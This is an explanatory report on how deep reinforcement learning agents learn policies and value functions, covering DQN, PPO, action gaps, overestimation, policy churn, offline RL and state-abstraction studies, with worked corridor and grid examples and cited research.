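# Policies and value functions in deep reinforcement learning: how they link states to actions, and where the link fails

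## What are a policy and a value function, and how does a network learn them?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks, and researchers have applied it to video games, simulated robots and language models. The agent learns a policy, a value function, or both. A policy gives an action, or a probability for each action, in each situation. A value function gives the reward to expect from a situation. Every policy has its own value function, and an accurate enough value function yields a good policy. Both functions matter most in situations absent from training, because the agent's behaviour there depends on what they happen to output.

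### States, actions and rewards

The standard mathematical description of the agent's task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. At each time step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and arrives in a next state s′. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. This assumption lets an algorithm work from the current state without storing the whole history (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*).

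The agent often receives less than the full state. In a 3D navigation task, the state may include the position and velocity of every object, while the agent's observation covers only what is in view. A single frame of a video game shows where a ball is but not which way it is moving. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) describes two common remedies: a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier steps, and frame stacking, which feeds the network the last few observations together. Researchers then usually treat the observation, or the stack, as if it were the state.

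The agent's aim is to maximise its return, the sum of future rewards with each one discounted by how far off it is:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task never ends. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10. Discounting also favours reaching rewards sooner. In an example from the textbook-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if reached in 15 steps and 0.84 if reached in 17. One can read the discount as a probability of 1 − γ that the interaction ends at the next step.

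### Policy, value and advantage

A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of action a in state s. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. Three quantities describe how well a policy does:

- The state value V(s) is the discounted reward expected from state s onward when the agent follows the policy.
- The action value Q(s,a) is the discounted reward expected after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on.
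- The advantage is Q(s,a) − V(s), or how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state.

V(s) is the average of the action values, weighted by the policy's probabilities, so under the same weights the advantages average to zero.

All three depend on the policy as well as the environment. Santana illustrates this with a state that can lead to only three courses of events, with returns of 5, 10 and −5. The state has a value of 0.5 under a policy that leads to them with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and 7.5 under a policy that leads to them with probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1.

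The return from now on equals the immediate reward plus γ times the return from the next step on. Taking the expected value of both sides gives the Bellman equation, which ties the value of each state to the values of its neighbours. If R(s,a) is the expected reward and P(s′|s,a) the probability of the next state, then

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ · Σ P(s′|s,a) · V(s′), summed over next states s′

V(s) = Σ π(a|s) · Q(s,a), summed over actions a

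An optimal policy is one whose value is at least as high as any other policy's in every state. Every MDP with finitely many states and actions has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic. For its values, a maximum replaces the average over actions, and the result is the Bellman optimality equations:

V(s) = max over a of Q(s,a)

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ · Σ P(s′|s,a) · (max over a′ of Q(s′,a′))

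Only the optimal values satisfy these equations. When the transition probabilities and rewards are known, value iteration finds the optimal values by starting from any guess and repeatedly updating every state's value with the right-hand side. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. The optimal policy takes the greedy action, the one with the highest action value, in every state.

### A corridor of five cells

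As an example, an agent can move left or right in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from the left. Moving left in cell 1 leaves the agent where it is. Entering cell 5 earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other move earns 0, and γ is 0.9.

Value iteration starts with a value of 0 everywhere. On the first pass, cell 4 rises to 1 because one move right from there earns the reward, and the other cells stay at 0. On the second pass, cell 3 rises to 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. On the third, cell 2 rises to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and on the fourth, cell 1 rises to 0.729. A fifth pass changes nothing, so the values satisfy the optimality equations. Cell 5 has a value of 0 because nothing follows after it.

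| Cell | V, optimal policy | Q of "right" | Q of "left" | V, random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.656 | 0.275 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.656 | 0.336 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.472 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.712 |

"Right" is the best action in every cell because it has the highest action value. From cell 3, moving right leads to cell 4 and is worth 0.9. Moving left leads to cell 2, which is worth 0.81, and the step of delay reduces this to 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. The action gap, which is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions, ranges from 0.073 in cell 1 to 0.19 in cell 4.

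The last column gives the values for a policy that moves left or right with equal probability. They are much lower because the agent takes longer to reach the reward. Under this policy, the advantage of "right" in cell 3 is +0.169 and that of "left" is −0.169. An agent that acted greedily on these values would still go right in every cell. In general, acting greedily on the exact values of any policy gives a policy that is at least as good. Many learning algorithms use this fact by alternating between estimating the current policy's values and improving the policy.

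The discount factor γ affects whether the action values favour "right" over "left". With γ = 1, every action value in the corridor is 1, since the agent can always reach the reward later, so the values no longer favour "right". With γ = 0, only "right" in cell 4 has a value above zero. *Reinforcement Learning* shows the same two failures in a similar small grid.

### From a table to a network

A table can easily hold four values, but not the values for a video game. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained agents to play Atari 2600 games from the screen image. Each input was four grey-scale frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2 to the power of 28,224 possible inputs. An agent could see only a tiny fraction of them, and a table gives no useful value for an input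 the agent has never seen.

A network replaces the table with a formula that computes a state's value using adjustable numbers called weights. Updating the weights after a visit to one state also changes the outputs for many others. The network can therefore assign a value to a state it has never seen, but that value is only the output of a formula fitted to other states.

The simplest such formula is a straight line. Suppose the agent has learned the optimal values of only cells 2 and 4, which are 0.81 and 1. A line through these points gives 0.905 for cell 3 and 0.715 for cell 1, close to the true values of 0.9 and 0.729. But if the corridor is extended by ten cells on the left, the line gives −0.235 for the leftmost cell, where the true value is 0.254. A negative value is impossible in this task because it has no negative rewards. A deep network is far more flexible than a line and will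 err in other ways, but training likewise constrains its outputs only through the states in the data.

### Learning action values: DQN

The deep Q-network (DQN) algorithm of Mnih and colleagues learns action values and has no separate policy. It learns from individual transitions that the agent experiences, so it doesn't need to know the transition probabilities. Each training step goes as follows.

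1. The network takes in the last four frames and outputs one number per action, its estimate of Q for that action. The games had between 4 and 18 actions, and one pass through the network covers them all.
2. The agent usually takes the greedy action, but sometimes a random one, so that it keeps exploring. The share of random actions fell from 100% to 10% over the first million frames and then stayed there.
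3. The agent stores the transition (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay memory, which holds the most recent million.
4. The algorithm draws 32 stored transitions at random and computes a target for each: r + γ · (max over a′ of Q(s′,a′)), or just r if the game ended.
5. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between the target and the network's current output for Q(s,a).

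The target is the right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation, except that it uses one experienced next state instead of summing over all possible ones. It is computed partly from the network's own estimates, which is called bootstrapping. In the corridor, suppose the network's highest estimate for cell 4 is 0.6. The target for going right from cell 3 is then 0.54 instead of the true 0.9, and it rises only as the estimate for cell 4 improves. An error in the estimate for one state can therefore spread to the states that lead to it.

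Replay is meant to keep this process stable. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so learning from them in order is inefficient. It also risks a feedback loop. If the greedy action is "left", most new data come from the left side of the screen, and the network trains on little else. Replay draws at random from a long memory, which mixes old and new behaviour. In 2015 the same group published a larger version, trained on 49 games. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, this version computes its targets with a frozen copy of the network, called the target network, and refreshes the copy only periodically so the targets do not shift with every weight update.

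The 2013 agents outperformed all earlier methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three. However, their Q estimates don't distinguish large bonuses from small ones. To keep errors on a similar scale across games, Mnih and colleagues set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training, so the estimates predict discounted counts of scoring events.

### Learning a policy: PPO

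Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) learns the policy directly. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), and *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes it as one of the most popular "on-policy" algorithms, which learn from data the current policy has just collected. DQN is off-policy because it learns about the greedy policy from data that older, partly random policies collected. PPO trains two functions together, an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates V(s) for that policy.

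Training aims to make an action more probable if it turned out better than the policy's average and less probable if it turned out worse. Each round has four stages.

First, several copies of the agent run the current policy for a fixed number of steps. They sample each action from the policy's probabilities, so exploration needs no extra mechanism.

Second, the algorithm estimates the advantage of each action taken. It starts from the one-step error

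δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

which compares what happened with what the critic had predicted. Suppose the policy in the corridor is still random and the critic is accurate. For a move right from cell 3, δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.712 − 0.472 = 0.169, which is exactly the advantage computed above. With an inaccurate critic, δ is off too. PPO implementations therefore usually add in the errors of later steps, with weights that shrink by a factor γλ at each step. This method is generalised advantage estimation. A higher λ relies more on rewards actually received, which reduces the bias that a poor critic introduces but makes the estimates noisier.

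Third, the algorithm updates the policy, making several passes over the same batch of data. This is the risky part, since repeated updates on one batch can push the policy far from the one that collected it. PPO limits the damage through the ratio ρ between an action's probability under the new policy and under the old one. For each action it maximises

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where A is the estimated advantage, ε is typically 0.2, and "clip" holds ρ between 0.8 and 1.2. If "right" had a probability of 0.5 and a positive advantage, the objective stops growing once the probability reaches 0.6. If "left" had a probability of 0.5 and a negative advantage, there is no further gain in pushing it below 0.4. The minimum ensures that a change in the wrong direction still counts in full.

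Finally, the algorithm trains the critic to reduce the squared error between its predictions and target returns computed from the batch. It then collects new data for the next round.

Clipping greatly improved performance when Schulman and colleagues compared variants on seven simulated robotics tasks. They scaled the scores so that the untrained random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with ε = 0.2, but −0.39 without clipping or any other penalty, largely because the agent ended up far worse than random on one task.

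PPO uses its critic only to compute advantages during training, so an engineer could delete the critic afterwards without changing the agent's behaviour. The critic's values estimate the expected return under the current policy, in the states which that policy visits. A DQN's action values, by contrast, determine which actions the agent takes, and they are trained to approximate those of the optimal policy.

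PPO is also used for language models, where the state is the text so far and an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the same clipped objective and learned value function. Some newer methods for language models drop the critic. For example, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each against the group's average.

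### The encoder and the heads

Whether it learns a policy or a value function, the network has two parts. Echchahed and Castro describe an encoder, which turns the observation into a shorter list of numbers called the representation, and a second part, which computes an action or a value from that representation. Researchers call the second part a head when it is small, often a single layer.

The 2015 DQN is a typical case, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) gives its dimensions. The encoder has three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image to detect local patterns. The first layer has 32 filters of 8 × 8 pixels, the second has 64 of 4 × 4, and the third has 64 of 3 × 3. A layer of 512 units follows, and its activations are the representation. The head is linear, so each action value is a weighted sum of those 512 numbers. Two states with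 the same representation therefore get the same action values, however different they look on screen.

A policy head for a small set of actions also starts with one score per action. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum. A critic's head outputs a single number. In PPO, the two heads can share an encoder, or the actor and critic can be separate networks. With a shared encoder, training maximises a single objective, which is the clipped policy term minus a multiple of the critic's squared error, usually plus a small bonus for keeping the policy's choices varied.

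Researchers have three main tools for finding out what such a network computes. A probe is a small, usually linear model trained to predict some quantity, such as an enemy's position, from the network's activations. In an intervention, researchers change the activations or weights and observe how the output or behaviour changes. A counterfactual edit changes one feature of the input, such as the position of a wall, and holds everything else fixed.

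### Levels and the ProcGen benchmark

Many environments use a generator, a program that produces a different level, such as a new maze layout, for each random seed, so an agent can be tested on new situations. Each level is a separate MDP drawn from a common distribution. *Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes between an agent's need to generalise across the states within one level and its need to generalise across levels.

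The most widely used test of the second kind is ProcGen, which Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues built at OpenAI and described in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2020). It has 16 games in the style of old video games, including CoinRun, in which the agent runs and jumps towards a coin. The generator varies the layout, the artwork, and where and when objects appear. In every game, the agent sees a colour image of 64 × 64 pixels and chooses from the same 15 actions, some of which do nothing in some games. The games need little memory, so Cobbe and colleagues used no frame stacking.

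The standard agent is PPO with the convolutional encoder from IMPALA, an earlier DeepMind system. With the smaller encoder from the 2015 DQN, the agent almost completely failed to learn these games. On the hard setting, the agent trains on 500 levels for 200 million steps. The easy setting needs about an eighth of the computing power, with a recommended 200 levels and 25 million steps. The agent is then tested, without further learning, on levels drawn from the full distribution, nearly all of which it has never seen.

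The generalisation gap is the average return on the training levels minus the average return on unseen levels. A small gap can mean the agent has learned to play the game, but Cobbe and colleagues also found small gaps in games where the agent did badly on both sets of levels.

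## How does a value estimate become an action, and how exact must it be?

An agent's value estimates are rarely exact, especially in states it did not see in training. How much these errors matter depends on how the agent uses the estimates to choose actions and on how close the available actions are in value.

### Routes from values to actions

DQN takes the action with the highest Q, which works when there are few actions to compare. A robot that sets the torque of each joint has infinitely many possible actions, so engineers usually train a second network to output an action with a high Q.

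An agent that has only V needs a model of the environment to compare actions. The model consists of the environment's rewards and transition probabilities, which the agent may have to learn. In a one-step lookahead, the agent uses the Bellman equation to compute each action's Q from V and the model, then takes the action with the highest Q.

A PPO agent chooses its actions using only its policy, not its critic. After training, a critic that is badly wrong on a new level therefore does not affect the agent's actions there, and an accurate critic cannot correct a bad policy.

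Some critic errors are harmless even during training. Suppose the critic's value for state s is too high by 1. The one-step error r + γV(s′) − V(s) is then too low by 1 for every action in s. On average this leaves the policy gradient unchanged, because the action probabilities sum to one and so cannot all fall together. An error in V(s′) does change the gradient, because it affects only the actions that lead to s′, making them look better or worse than the alternatives.

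### Only the order within a state matters

A greedy agent's behaviour depends only on which action has the highest value in each state. Adding a function of the state alone to Q doesn't change which action that is. In the corridor, adding 5 to both action values in cell 1 and subtracting 3 from both in cell 4 would rate cell 1 far above cell 4, although cell 4 is actually better, but the agent would still go right everywhere. The advantage is Q minus V(s), so acting greedily on it gives the same behaviour as acting greedily on Q.

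Two agents can therefore behave identically with very different value functions, and a value function's average error doesn't reliably predict behaviour. An error of 5 can leave the chosen action unchanged if all actions in a state share it, while an error of 0.05 can change the choice if it affects only one of them.

Such shifts do matter in one-step lookahead, which compares the values of different next states, so an error in one of those values can change the chosen action. In DQN, bootstrapping also carries such an error into the values of earlier states.

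### The action gap

The action gap is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions in a state. If the error in every action's estimated value is less than half this gap, the best action still has the highest estimate, so the greedy choice doesn't change.

In the corridor, an agent d steps from the goal gets γ^(d−1) by moving right. Moving left costs two extra steps and gives γ^(d+1). The gap is the difference, γ^(d−1)(1 − γ²). (In cell 1 it is smaller, because moving left into the wall costs only one extra step.) In a longer corridor the gaps would be:

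| Steps to goal | Gap, γ = 0.9 | Gap, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.0199 |
| 20 | 0.0257 | 0.0164 |
| 50 | 0.0011 | 0.0122 |

Next to the goal, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 shrinks the gap almost tenfold. Far from the goal, γ = 0.99 gives the larger gap because it discounts the reward less. As a share of the best action's value, the gap is the same at every distance, 19% with γ = 0.9 and about 2% with γ = 0.99.

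Gaps between action values are often small because the optimal Q-value of a bad action assumes that the agent takes it once and then behaves optimally. Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, illustrate this with an agent that can repeatedly eat cake, which earns an immediate reward but risks a permanent bad state. The value of "cake" describes eating it once and then abstaining forever, so it is only slightly below the value of "no cake". An agent with a small error in its estimates may then choose cake every time and earn a much lower return than either value. The same problem arises in video games and robotics, where the agent acts many times a second and a single action changes little.

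### How much return can errors cost?

Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved a limit on the damage. If every estimate of Q is within ε of the optimal value, a greedy agent loses at most

2ε / (1 − γ)

of the optimal return, whichever state it starts from. To prefer a worse action, the agent must have an estimate for it at least as high as for the best one, which is possible only if their true values differ by at most 2ε. Each choice therefore costs at most 2ε. In the worst case the agent pays this at every step, and the discounted sum 2ε + γ2ε + γ²2ε + … equals the bound. For one-step lookahead with V and an exact model, the bound is 2γε/(1 − γ).

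The bound is 20ε with γ = 0.9 and 200ε with γ = 0.99, and it can be much larger than the actual loss. In the five-cell corridor, the smallest gap between the values of the two actions is 0.073, so errors of up to 0.03 cause no loss, although the bound allows a loss of 0.6. Errors of 0.05 can reverse the order of the estimates in cell 1, lowering "right" from 0.729 to 0.679 and raising "left" from 0.656 to 0.706. An agent that starts there then pushes against the wall forever and loses the full 0.729. An agent that starts in any other cell still loses nothing.

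Singh and Yee also warn that an agent can lose little discounted return and still fail at its task. With γ = 0.9, a state 50 steps from the goal is worth only 0.0057, so an agent that never reaches the goal from there loses almost no discounted return.

Agents often act almost optimally while their value estimates are still far off. Farahmand (2011), in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, explained this for tasks with two actions. If the two actions rarely have close values, the average loss from acting on the estimates shrinks faster than the value error, in proportion to the error raised to a power above one. Farahmand ran value iteration on a random-walk task with 500 states and γ = 0.95. Each pass multiplied the value error by γ and the loss by about γ to the power 1.85. At those rates, it takes about 45 passes to cut the value error tenfold and about 24 to cut the loss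 tenfold.

Since only the order matters, one can also train a network on values altered to widen the gaps between actions. Bellemare and colleagues did this with a version of advantage learning. Their version subtracts α · (V(s) − Q(s,a)) from the usual training target, where V(s) is the highest current estimate in the state and α is between 0 and 1. The target for the greedy action stays the same and the others fall. If the values converge, each gap ends up 1/(1 − α) times as large. With α = 0.5, "left" in cell 3 of the corridor would fall from 0.729 to 0.558, while "right" would stay at 0.9.

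Bellemare and colleagues proved that rules of this kind still lead to an optimal policy when a table stores the values exactly. They then tested the change in DQN, where no such guarantee holds. With advantage learning, the network no longer estimates the true Q of the worse actions, but it usually plays better. Across 60 Atari games, it scored significantly higher than standard DQN on 37 and lower on one. The median improvement was 8.4%.

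### Overestimation

DQN's training target includes the maximum of several noisy value estimates, which is too high on average. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The higher estimate is +1 three times out of four, so the maximum averages 0.5. This bias grows with more actions and is largest when the gap between their true values is small. If one of the two actions is truly worth 2 more than the other, errors of this size can never put the worse action ahead, and the bias disappears.

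Overestimation would not affect the choice of action in a state if it raised all the action values there equally. But it raises some states' values more than others, and bootstrapping passes the excess back to the actions that lead to those states. An agent can then prefer an action because it leads to a state with noisier estimates.

Double Q-learning reduces the bias by using one set of weights to pick the next action and another to value it. An error that makes an action look best is then less likely to also inflate that action's value. Wider gaps between action values may also reduce the bias. Bellemare and colleagues found that their altered rules gave lower and more realistic state values than DQN on a recorded game of Space Invaders, and suggested reduced bias as the reason.

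### Policy churn

Small errors also change constantly during training, because each update alters the network's output in many states at once. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often this changes the greedy action by comparing networks one update apart on states from the replay memory, in 15 Atari games. In DQN with double Q-learning, a single update on 32 transitions changed the greedy action in about 9% of states. In R2D2, a larger agent with a recurrent network, an update changed it in about 6%. At a rate of 10%, the greedy action in the average state would change a million times over ten million updates.

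Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it takes to change the greedy action in 10% of states. The median answer was 1,000 updates, but the true figure was about one.

The churn dropped sharply only when the researchers trained a linear function instead of a deep network. It continued when they fixed the distribution of the training data and when they replaced bootstrapped targets with the returns the agent actually received, so shifting data and bootstrapping were minor causes. They propose that the churn comes from noisy updates to a network in which every update can affect every state. Small action gaps also contribute, since advantage learning widened them and substantially reduced the churn.

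Most of these changes in the greedy action seem to make little difference to the score. Late in training on Pong, the agent played about as well as possible even though each update still changed its greedy action in about 5% of states. In many states, several actions lead to the same result, such as when a character is falling and the controls do nothing.

The churn even helps the agent explore. In many games, agents learned well after they stopped taking random actions early in training. Performance collapsed in most games when the agents also chose actions using a copy of the network refreshed only every 120,000 frames, which removed most of the churn from their behaviour.

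### Is the best policy simpler than its values?

A policy leaves out how good each state is, so it could be simpler to represent than Q. A network with the common ReLU activation computes a piecewise-linear function, which divides the states into regions and applies a different linear formula in each. Counting these regions is one way to measure how simple the function is. *Visualizing and Understanding Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Cohan, 2021) mapped them for a small PPO policy that moves along a line to a goal. The regions became finer during training, especially around the goal.

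Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared the number of linear pieces in policies and Q-functions for tasks with two actions and a single number between 0 and 1 as the state. In these tasks, a greedy policy has at most twice as many pieces as the Q-function it comes from, but the Q-function can have far more pieces than the policy. In one randomly generated task, the optimal policy had 765 pieces and the optimal Q-function had about 40,000.

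Dong and colleagues' main result, however, is that both functions can be far more complex than the environment. They built a task around the binary digits of the state. Each step shifts the digits one place to the left, and the agent earns a reward of about 1 when the first digit is 1. The agent can also add a small amount that, ignoring carries, flips one digit far down the sequence. The best policy flips that digit if it would otherwise be 0. This rule is easy to state, but the digit alternates between 0 and 1 so often across the range of states that the policy has 2^(H+1) pieces, where H = 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, the policy has 2,048 pieces, while the rules for the next state need at most three per action. They also proved that even a policy with 92% of the optimal return needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with H.

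Lookahead can make up for a network that is too simple. In the random task with 765 policy pieces, DQN failed to find a near-optimal policy even with 16,384 hidden units. Planning three steps ahead with a learned model and using the network's values only after those steps gave near-optimal results. But in the realistic simulated robot tasks that Dong and colleagues tried, a large enough network could represent a Q that matched the best known performance.

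*Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) gives a clearer case of a simple policy with complex values. The state is a circuit of logic gates and the gate outputs computed so far. Each action computes one gate, and the agent earns a reward if the final output is 1. Acting well is easy because the agent only has to pick a gate whose inputs are ready. But the value of the starting state depends on the final output, so finding it means working through the whole circuit. Feng and Zhong proved that a network with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable width can represent the optimal policy but not the optimal Q, assuming the standard conjecture that such networks cannot solve every problem that an ordinary computer solves efficiently. A greedy agent does not need to know how much the state is worth. It would behave the same way using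 a function that gave 1 to every uncomputed gate with ready inputs and 0 to the rest.

This ordering does not always hold, since Feng and Zhong also built tasks in which the policy and the values are both hard to represent. They then trained agents on four simulated robots and fitted new networks to the policy and to Q. The relative error was larger for Q in every environment and at every network size tried. The exact optimal functions for these robots are unknown, so this comparison depends on how good the trained agents were.

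### What limits agents that learn from fixed data?

A network that can represent a good policy may still fail to learn it. This is easiest to study in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns only from a fixed dataset. Overestimating an action's value is more dangerous here, because the agent cannot try the action and find out that it is bad. Researchers had therefore mostly blamed poor results on inaccurate values.

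Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, tested this by separating the two stages. They first trained a value function and then extracted a policy from it, varying the amount of data for each stage. Across eight environments and 15,488 training runs, they compared three extraction methods:

- Weighted imitation copies the actions in the dataset, giving exponentially more weight to those with a higher advantage.
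- Sampling draws several actions from a policy that imitates the dataset and takes the one with the highest Q.
- Constrained gradient ascent adjusts the policy's actions in the direction that raises Q, with a penalty for straying from the dataset.

The extraction method often mattered more than the way the values were learned. For a simulated walking robot, the average scores were:

| Extraction method | Estimates of optimal values | Estimates of the data-collecting policy's values |
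|---|---|---|
| Weighted imitation | 99 | 94 |
| Sampling | 140 | 125 |
| Constrained gradient ascent | 191 | 193 |

Constrained gradient ascent matched or beat weighted imitation in 15 of 16 settings. Weighted imitation can only blend actions already in the data, and a few examples with very high weights can dominate its training. The value estimates were the main limit in one large maze with rare rewards and long routes. Every extraction method scored 0 there when it used the values of the policy that collected the data, and between 12 and 24 when it used estimates of the optimal values.

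To find where the policies went wrong, Park and colleagues then let trained agents continue learning in the environment on six tasks, and compared their actions with those of a near-optimal expert. In many of the tasks, the extra training brought the agents closer to the expert in the states they visited themselves, but hardly changed the difference in states from the original dataset. The policies had apparently learned nearly all they could about the states in the data, and the remaining errors were mostly in unfamiliar ones. Distance from the expert is an imperfect measure, since a different action can be just as good, but it predicted performance best when measured in the unfamiliar states.

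Park and colleagues kept the value function fixed and, at test time, shifted each action slightly in the direction that increased Q. This improved performance on many of the eight tasks they tried, without further training. The value function therefore contained useful information about unfamiliar states that the policy network had not learned.

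## Does the network group states by their value or by their best action?

A network gives similar outputs for states it represents similarly. It could represent two states similarly because they have the same value, or because the same action is best in both. These two ways of grouping states can differ greatly, and they affect what the network can reuse in a new situation.

### Three reasons to merge two states

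Researchers first studied such groupings, under the name state abstraction, as a way to make a task smaller. The strictest common rule is bisimulation. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to each group of bisimilar states with the same probability. For example, two game screens that differ only in a decorative background would be bisimilar. Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, gave an algorithm that finds the coarsest grouping of this kind and builds a smaller MDP from it.

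An MDP homomorphism also allows actions to be renamed, and the renaming can differ from state to state. This report calls two states MDP-symmetric if they match in this way. *SMDP Homomorphisms* (Ravindran and Barto, 2003) explains that matching state-action pairs have the same optimal value. An optimal policy for the smaller task is also optimal for the original task once its actions are translated back.

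Policy symmetry ignores rewards and dynamics and groups states that share a best action.

Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, illustrate homomorphism with a grid of 2 × 2 cells. The goal is the top right cell, and the agent can move up, down, left or right. Suppose that reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the episode, that moving into a wall leaves the agent in place, and that γ is 0.9. The optimal values are then:

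| Cell | Q of "up" | Q of "down" | Q of "left" | Q of "right" | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Top left | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Bisimulation merges none of these cells. It keeps the top left and bottom right separate, for example, because "right" earns the reward from the top left but not from the bottom right. But reflecting the grid across the diagonal from bottom left to top right swaps those two cells, and it swaps "up" with "right" and "down" with "left". With the actions renamed this way, the two cells' rows in the table are identical. A homomorphism therefore merges them, which reduces the task from four states to three and from 16 state-action pairs to 8.

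Policy symmetry separates the same two cells because the best action is "right" in one and "up" in the other. In the bottom left cell, both actions are equally good. If the policy goes right there, policy symmetry groups that cell with the top left one, although their values differ (0.9 and 1).

Merging states by best action can prevent value learning from finding the best policy. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors, each leading to a room where the best action is to open a chest. The left chest holds a reward of 10 and the right chest a reward of 1. If the two rooms are merged, they share a single value, so Q-learning assigns both doors the same value. A policy that stores "take the left door" still gets the larger reward. Walsh, Li and Littman (2006) state more generally in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* that planning or Q-learning on states merged by best action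 can end in a suboptimal policy, while methods that search for a policy directly may still work.

Few states in realistic tasks match exactly, so researchers also use graded versions of these rules. A bisimulation metric measures how far two states are from being bisimilar. For each action, it combines the difference in the states' rewards with the distance between their next states, then takes the largest total. Echchahed and Castro explain that the optimal values of two states never differ by more than this distance. But this limit can be loose. In the 2 × 2 grid, the distance between the top left and bottom right cells is at least 1, although their values are equal. Taylor, Precup and Panagaden (2008) defined a distance that takes renamed actions into account. It is zero exactly when two states are MDP-symmetric, and it gives a tighter limit on the difference in value.

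Engineers can train an encoder to reproduce such distances. Standard DQN and PPO do not train for this, so any grouping in their networks is a by-product of learning the task.

### Early maps of DQN's representation

Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, looked for groups of states in DQN agents that played Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman. They recorded the 512 activations of the last hidden layer in 120,000 game states and plotted each state as a point using t-SNE, a method that tries to keep near neighbours close together. They coloured the points by the network's value estimate and by hand-made features such as the ball's position, then interpreted the clusters by eye.

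In Breakout, the clusters matched the stages of a strategy. The agent first digs a tunnel through the left side of the bricks and then keeps the ball above them, which scores points quickly. The estimated value rises as the tunnel nears completion. One cluster came from a bug in the emulator that lets the ball through an unfinished tunnel. The network gave the states in this cluster high values, similar to those in the other tunnel clusters. Zahavy and colleagues took this as evidence that the representation reflects the game's dynamics as well as its pixels.

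The clusters reflected more than value. In Seaquest, a submarine must rescue divers before its oxygen runs out. The map separated states with a collected diver from states without one, even though having a diver did not raise the value estimate. The agent never collected more than two of the six divers needed for the large bonus.

A t-SNE map can suggest groups, but it cannot measure how distinct they are. Earlier proofs show that well-separated clusters do appear on the map, but *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that data with arbitrarily weak clusters can produce the same map as data with strong ones. This is because adding a constant to all the squared distances doesn't change the map. If the squared distances are 1 within clusters and 9 between them, adding 1,000 gives 1,001 and 1,009, so the points are almost equally far apart but the map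 is the same. Bergam and colleagues also made visible clusters disappear by adding a single point to the data.

Even an accurate map of a trained network's activations does not show what training contributed. Consecutive frames of a game look alike, so an untrained network would also give many of them similar activations.

### A labyrinth with known symmetries

Halvagal and colleagues measured similarity directly, before and after training. Their agent navigates a maze modelled on one that neuroscientists built for mice, with six two-way choices on the way to the goal. The agent receives an image of the maze from above, moves in four directions and earns a reward of 1 at the goal. The maze is small enough to work out exactly which states are MDP-symmetric and which share a best action. For example, two matching dead ends off the same junction are MDP-symmetric, even if the agent must move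 up to leave one and down to leave the other.

One network was trained with DQN and the other with PPO until both solved the maze consistently. Both used the same encoder architecture, with two convolutional layers followed by two layers of 128 units, and differed only in their heads. PPO's actor and critic shared the encoder.

For each layer, Halvagal and colleagues subtracted the average activations across states from each state's activations, then computed the cosine similarity of each pair of states. The similarity is 1 if the two lists of activations point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. They then compared the average similarity of all pairs with the averages for MDP-symmetric pairs and for pairs with the same best action.

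After training, DQN's representations were similar for MDP-symmetric states and much less so for states that shared only a best action. PPO showed the opposite pattern. Both patterns appeared before the agents reached their best performance.

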